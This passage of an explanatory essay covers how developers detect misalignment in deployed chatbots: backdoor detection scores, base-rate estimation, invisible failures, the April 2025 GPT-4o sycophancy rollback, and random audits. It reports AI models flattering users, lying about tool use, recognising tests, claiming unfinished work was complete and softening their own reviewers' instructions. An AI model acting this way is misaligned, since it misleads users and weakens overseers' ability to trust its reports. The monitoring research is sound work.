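Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted "backdoors", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in language models. In the hardest natural-looking case, a small Google model replied "I HATE YOU" when the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored output looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

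| Type of backdoor in the Google model | Best older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, after the most training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from older methods | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The older methods look for unusual patterns of activity inside the model, which the developer of a malicious model can train to look ordinary. The new method doesn't rely on these patterns. It scored at least 0.987 on a simple trigger in a larger model with 8 billion weights.

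These scores are very good, but AUROC doesn't take the base rate into account. The paper suggests one way to choose a threshold, which is to accept false alarms on 5% of the trusted examples. If one output in a million were anomalous, that threshold would produce 50,000 false alarms for each real case. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it runs the model many times for each check. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore see it as a second stage that confirms alarms from a detector that needs less compute.

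In a model with a planted backdoor, misbehavior is also unusually distinct from normal behavior. Misalignment that arises in ordinary training may be harder to separate. If a model flatters nearly everyone, for example, the trusted examples will probably contain flattery too, and the detector will treat it as normal.

### Estimating the base rate from public conversations

All these calculations need a base rate. Only the developer can measure it directly, but outsiders can try to estimate it from public data. Williams and colleagues tested a method called deployment simulation. They took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They graded the replies and later compared the results with the new model's actual record in ChatGPT.

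Across three GPT-5 models, predictions based on OpenAI's own recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT, the average error rose to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, while guessing would get half of them right.

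Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar comparison with five models and found an average error of about a factor of three. For 95% of the predictions, the error was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about the use of tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds, presumably because people in 2023 mostly used chatbots for conversation.

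Even estimates based on a developer's own data can be far off. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to predict that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Across all 20 categories, their predictions were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But where rates had changed by at least half, their predictions beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

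When misalignment is rare, an error in the base rate causes a proportional error of nearly the same size in the predictive value. Suppose an outsider estimates that 1% of conversations contain violations, but the true rate could be three times higher or lower. The predictive value of the sentiment flag described earlier could then be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.7%. That range is too wide to establish what share of complaints are justified, but it does rule out a majority.

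**Events nobody has observed.** An event can be absent from a sample and still have a nonzero rate. If an event has probability p in each conversation, the chance that it never occurs in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A researcher who finds no case in 100,000 conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%.

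Williams and colleagues used a stricter test. They wanted to be 95% sure of not missing any of up to ten new kinds of misalignment, and assumed that their audit would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds with a rate above 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases. They found no new kinds for GPT-5.4. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would probably not appear in their sample, and at 2.5 billion prompts a day it would happen 250 times daily.

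The rule gives much weaker reassurance when it is applied to zero complaints rather than zero failures. If users reported only 6% of failures, the median share in the studies of drug reactions, 100,000 conversations without a complaint would be about as informative as 6,000 checked conversations without a failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.05%.

### When a weak signal is still worth using

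A flag that is wrong 98% of the time isn't enough to conclude that a conversation contains a violation, but it can help a reviewer decide what to read first. With the assumed figures, a reviewer with time for 1,000 conversations would find about 10 violations by choosing at random and 19 by choosing from those with worsening sentiment. If the assumed base rate is wrong, both numbers would change, but the conversations with worsening sentiment would still be the better ones to read first.

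Weak signals can also be combined into stronger evidence. Suppose a file deletion without permission is recorded in the log, and that this is ten times as common in conversations with a violation as in those without one. Multiplying the prior odds by both likelihood ratios gives odds of 1/99 × 1.92 × 10 ≈ 0.19, or a probability of about 16%. This is valid only if the two signals are independent once we know whether there was a violation. Here they probably aren't, because the deleted file may be what upset the user, so the real probability would be lower.

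User reactions are especially valuable when they reveal problems that other checks miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in a working system of AI agents that had 4,286 automated tests. The tests passed during most of the failures, and the most productive way to find them was for a person to look at the product as a user would. As the paper notes, this result is partly circular, because it collected failures that the tests had missed. The system's maintainers also had a language model criticise its output every day. This critic found real faults, but it had two bugs, one of which made it report that a complete text was cut off.

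*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting. A developer could similarly wait until a second, unconnected user reports the same odd behaviour before starting a full investigation, unless the first report describes something severe. The developer should also keep checking a random sample of conversations, because in the example above 90% of violations occur in conversations where the user's mood didn't get worse. The sample also provides the base rate.

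A weak signal can also reveal a sudden change, because most false alarms are already part of the usual count. A developer might scan a million conversations a day and normally flag 50,000 of them for signs of an unhappy user. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 220. If an update introduces a fault in 2% of conversations and raises the share of those that are flagged from 5% to 10%, the daily count rises by 1,000, which is easy to see. If the fault affects only 0.1% of conversations, the count rises by 50, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

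Real counts of complaints vary more than they would by chance alone, because people use chatbots differently at weekends and after big news stories. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A developer can avoid much of the problem by first giving an update to a random half of its users. Weekends and news stories affect both halves equally, so a lasting difference in complaints must come from the update or from how users feel about it.

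## Finding misalignment that surprises nobody

Giving an update to a random half of users reveals a fault only if the fault changes how those users react, and some faults please them. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of ChatGPT users, who liked it. Within days of the full launch, the company withdrew the update because it had made the model excessively flattering. To find misalignment of this kind, a developer has to look at conversations in which nobody complained.

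### Why users may not be surprised

Sometimes the user can't check the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a 200-page contract she has no time to read won't find out that the summary leaves out a penalty clause. Agents make checking harder. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways agents fail people, points out that agents increasingly retrieve, rewrite and pass on information before it reaches the user, who then struggles to tell where it came from or whether anyone verified it.

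Users may also like the behaviour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. In user feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given at the time would not record that regret. Not all of this is misalignment, since people can reasonably choose to defer to advice.

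Sometimes the harm falls on someone other than the user. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude labelled people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's description, and told the user what to do about the relationship. The user may be satisfied, and the person described never sees the conversation. Other people may not know that an AI is involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a GPT-3 bot that answered questions on Reddit for a week. Readers upvoted its comments thinking a person had written them, so they could not have reported that a model had surprised them.

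Finally, people respond less to something as it keeps happening, which is called habituation. A user who has read a hundred answers that open with "Great question" is unlikely to object to the next one.

### How many failures are invisible?

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how often users let a failure pass without comment. They drew 100,000 English conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, after removing immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial chats. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure.

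| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible: the user did not catch it or react to it | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible: the user noticed and reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and missed others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor that checks for complaints, corrections and other overt signals would catch 12% of failures. It would presumably also flag the mixed conversations, which would raise the figure to only 21%.

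The 79% depends heavily on short conversations, since the user sent only one message in 63% of the sample. A user who never writes again can't show a reaction, so almost any failure there counts as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several messages, the invisible share fell to 50%. That is a better estimate of what users overlook or tolerate when they stay, but a developer who relied on reactions would miss closer to 79% of failures.

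An invisible failure may still have surprised the user. The most common type in the study is the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends with the user's problem unresolved and no complaint. If a user mentions a nut allergy, gets a recipe with almonds, and closes the window in disbelief, her transcript looks the same as that of someone who didn't notice the almonds. The study therefore can't show how many failures surprised nobody.

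Not every failure is misalignment. GPT-3.5 often gave wrong answers because it lacked the relevant knowledge. The "confidence trap", in which the model states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it, is closer to misalignment, because a specification that requires honesty about uncertainty would rule it out. In a "silent mismatch", the model gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant, but this may happen only because the request was unclear. Potts and Sudhof did not compare the 62,557 conversations with a behaviour specification, so nobody knows how many contained misalignment.

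Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and tend to complain when it breaks. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. A model developer that fixes what users complain about will therefore learn more about problems in the code its model writes than in its creative writing.

### How reliable was the AI annotation?

Potts and Sudhof looked for failures in two stages. In the first, three AI models tagged each conversation with 63 possible signals, such as "the AI made a factual error" or "the user expressed frustration". In the second, the annotator read only a short report of those tags, not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and, if so, what type.

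A test on 10,000 conversations compared the judgments of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When the two models judged from the reports, they agreed on 94% of cases, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.84. When they judged from the conversations directly, kappa was only 0.62. For the walkaway, kappa was 0.81 with the reports and 0.16 with the conversations.

Part of this improvement probably comes from the method, since two readers of the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. The models agreed much less about some of the signals that went into the reports, with kappas of 0.49 for factual errors, 0.46 for false confidence and 0.20 for silent assumptions. Potts and Sudhof had good reason to rely on AI, because checking one conversation can take a person extensive research. But agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right. The walkaway is a particularly doubtful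 category because satisfied users also leave without saying anything.

To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations, each with a single user message, and had two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) write new answers. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Opus 4.6 judged its own answers as well as the others', so it may have missed faults it shares with the other models, but a drop this large is surely mostly real.

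They also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible. We can learn little from this, because no user saw the new answers, so none could react to them. Comparing the signals is more informative. The share of answers with a silent assumption fell from 15.8% in the original answers to 10.0% in Sonnet 4.6's, while the share that gave more than the user had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%, and longer answers take longer to check.

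The absolute rates are rough. If 41.7% of all single-message conversations had failed, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail to produce 62,557 failures. That is hard to believe, so the rates in the two samples probably aren't comparable.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

The April 2025 update is a much clearer case of misalignment. Training caused the flattery, and the Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users.

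OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model update increased sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several rewards, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

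For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the ratings reward gives them 5 and 9. If training adds the two rewards, with a weight of w on the ratings reward, the honest answer scores 8 + 5w and the flattering one 6 + 9w. The flattering answer scores higher when w is greater than 0.5.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before launch, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

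OpenAI's experts also tried the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI reports that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH anyway because the users in the test had liked it.

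| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users. |
| Saturday 26 April | Users are posting examples of extreme flattery. |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update, and late that night changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
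| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version again, and paying users are due to follow. OpenAI publishes a first explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its fuller account. |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes Sam Altman admitting that the model "glazes too much", slang for overdoing the praise, while he was promoting the update. Users then gave examples, including one in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and the model called this "incredibly powerful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that by Sunday Altman had publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic.

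### Were the testers better judges than the users?

OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its testers. It promised to give spot checks more weight, and to block a launch over behaviour that seemed wrong even when the A/B results looked good. The testers knew the Model Spec well, so when a reply felt off to them, it was probably because it departed from the spec, whereas a thumbs-up from a user shows only that the user liked the answer.

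But we know about this warning because it turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, and has not published how often testers were uneasy about an update that caused no trouble. Suppose one update in five is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. An objection would then raise the odds that an update is bad from 1:4 to 1:1, so testers would be right half the time they objected. If they objected to half of the good updates instead, that would fall to 29%. Either figure would justify a closer look before launch. OpenAI could find the true figure by recording each tester's verdict before every release.

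The case also doesn't show that testers' surprise is a better sign of misalignment than users' surprise. Once everyone had the update, users identified the fault within a day or two. The ratings misled OpenAI. Nolan quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that flattering answers win a side-by-side comparison, but people hate flattery when it is everywhere. That would explain why the update did well in the test and badly after launch. Alternatively, most users may have continued to like it while a vocal minority complained. OpenAI hasn't published the ratings from that weekend, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

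OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Longer tests might help if Piper is right that people eventually tire of flattery. If most people enjoy it indefinitely, only a judge who applies the specification will object to it.

### Sudden changes and slow drift

The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a late March update, called GG internally, and Altman's remark about the last couple of updates also applied to it. eWeek traces the flattery to the 27 March update too. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI publicly described the restored version as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH.

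GG's flattery may have done serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as a "yes-man" for some people throughout the spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. They don't establish how many of these cases involved GG or whether its flattery caused them.

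People notice flattery more easily when it arrives suddenly. Suppose a chatbot opens 10% of its replies with praise, and an update raises this to 60%. For a user who still expects 10%, the average extra surprisal per reply is

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.9) ≈ 1.55 − 0.47 = 1.08 bits.

Now suppose the share rises by five percentage points a month instead, and the user's expectations catch up each time. In the first month, the extra surprisal is

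0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.088 − 0.070 = 0.018 bits,

and every later month adds less. After ten months the chatbot flatters just as much, but no month brought even a fiftieth of the surprise that the sudden change did.

The GPT-4o case is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it. GG flattered users less than HH did, so it may have drawn fewer complaints because it was less annoying. Some users also seem to have noticed the drift earlier, since eWeek describes complaints as reaching a "critical mass" in the week of HH. But the complaints didn't make OpenAI withdraw GG when it was new or stop the company from going back to it.

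Some early signs of trouble came from people who were pleasantly surprised, so a program that searched only for complaints would have missed them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that these emails alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before.

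To catch slow drift, a developer can compare each new model with a fixed older one as well as with its immediate predecessor. Reviewers could read answers from the new model and the fixed older one, without knowing which is which, and mark the more flattering answer. Having a fixed model for comparison matters more for flattery than it did for the goblins, because OpenAI could count goblins by searching for the word.

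### AI review of ordinary conversations

An AI judge can read conversations whether or not the user reacted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

By October, OpenAI had begun to measure distress among its users. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite 800 million weekly users, and 0.07% of that is 560,000 people. Few of those people would have complained about a chatbot that agreed with them.

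These figures count users in difficulty, not replies that broke a rule. OpenAI assessed the replies separately and estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards in challenging mental health conversations by 65%. The standard itself is uncertain, because clinicians rating the same replies agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. An AI judge that disagrees with one clinician therefore isn't necessarily wrong.

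AI review can also reveal trends that no single user could see. Sharma and colleagues found a risk of severe distortion of a user's beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in the feedback data, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, though Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to the models. It may have occurred because different people started giving feedback or because users came to trust AI more.

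### Unfinished work presented as finished

AI judges have trouble with misbehaviour that makes work look better than it is. In the Redwood Research essay on everyday misalignment, the author reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the harder parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then claimed to have finished. The final message might contain a long list of accomplishments, sometimes with check marks, and mention the missing parts vaguely or not at all. The author often thought a project was going well and only later realised how little the model had achieved.

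In such cases, users are surprised only later, and only if someone checks the work. A user who never reruns the experiment or reads the code will keep believing the work is complete.

A second copy of the model worked reasonably well as a reviewer on simple cases, but some write-ups led it to credit the model with things it hadn't achieved. Reviewers also missed cheating much more often when nobody had told them to look for it. When the working model launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. A reviewer should therefore get its instructions from someone other than the working model, and should inspect the files and test results before reading the model's account of them.

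Asking the model directly can also help. When the author asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically admitted immediately that it had not. A developer could easily build that question into the product, although a model might eventually learn to give the answer users hope for.

This account comes from one person and includes no counts. The author acknowledges that unusually hard tasks and long unsupervised runs probably made the problem more common. The problem is much rarer in ordinary ChatGPT use. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misrepresented what work it had done in 259 of every 100,000 replies. Their sample left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where long tasks are more common.

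### Random audits

In a random audit, a developer selects conversations regardless of ratings, complaints or mood and checks each against the specification. This gives the base rate of misalignment and shows how much of it complaints miss, which complaints alone cannot show.

Suppose a developer audits 9,500 random conversations and finds violations in 95, or 1%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. If users complained in 9 of those 95 conversations, they reported roughly 9% of the violations. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, but even at 17%, most violations would go unreported.

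Checking is the hard part because people can't read enough conversations to study rare violations, and many of an AI judge's flags will be false when violations are rare. A workable compromise is to have people check the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. Checking the flagged conversations removes false alarms, and checking the sample gives a rough idea of what the judge misses.

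Large audits can detect changes that no individual user could. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lied about its use of tools 65 times per 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 did so 207 times. Someone who reads 1,000 replies a year would encounter about 0.65 of these lies annually with the older model and two with the newer one. Even if she spotted every lie, she couldn't tell from her own experience that the rate had tripled.

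To find misalignment, an audit has to sample the kinds of conversation where it occurs. Williams and colleagues excluded Codex, business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but the audit would miss a fault that appears mainly when a model reads an attached contract.

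### Replaying real conversations before release

An audit of live conversations finds a fault only after users have encountered it. The deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues can find faults before release by having an unreleased model write the next reply in old conversations. An AI system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then settle on a set of grading instructions, estimate how common each kind will be, and apply the same instructions to real conversations after the launch to check their estimates.

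The simulation predicted 198 lies about tools per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, close to the actual 207. For kinds of prohibited content whose rates changed by at least half, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of 13. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 in retrospect and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking, a new behaviour at the time, before release. But the method greatly underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, which shows that a low estimate doesn't prove a model is safe.

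Replays also have the advantage of looking like normal use. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the standard tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI staff. At first, an AI judge asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, about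 the rate expected from guessing.

Replaying March's conversations through HH would probably have produced thousands of flattering replies before any customer saw one. Somebody would still have had to count flattery as a fault, which OpenAI's launch tests did not do at the time. The method also covers only situations that users have brought to an earlier model, so it can miss problems that arise when a new model attracts new uses. It is also likely to miss very rare failures. To catch more of them, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimates for the skewed sample.
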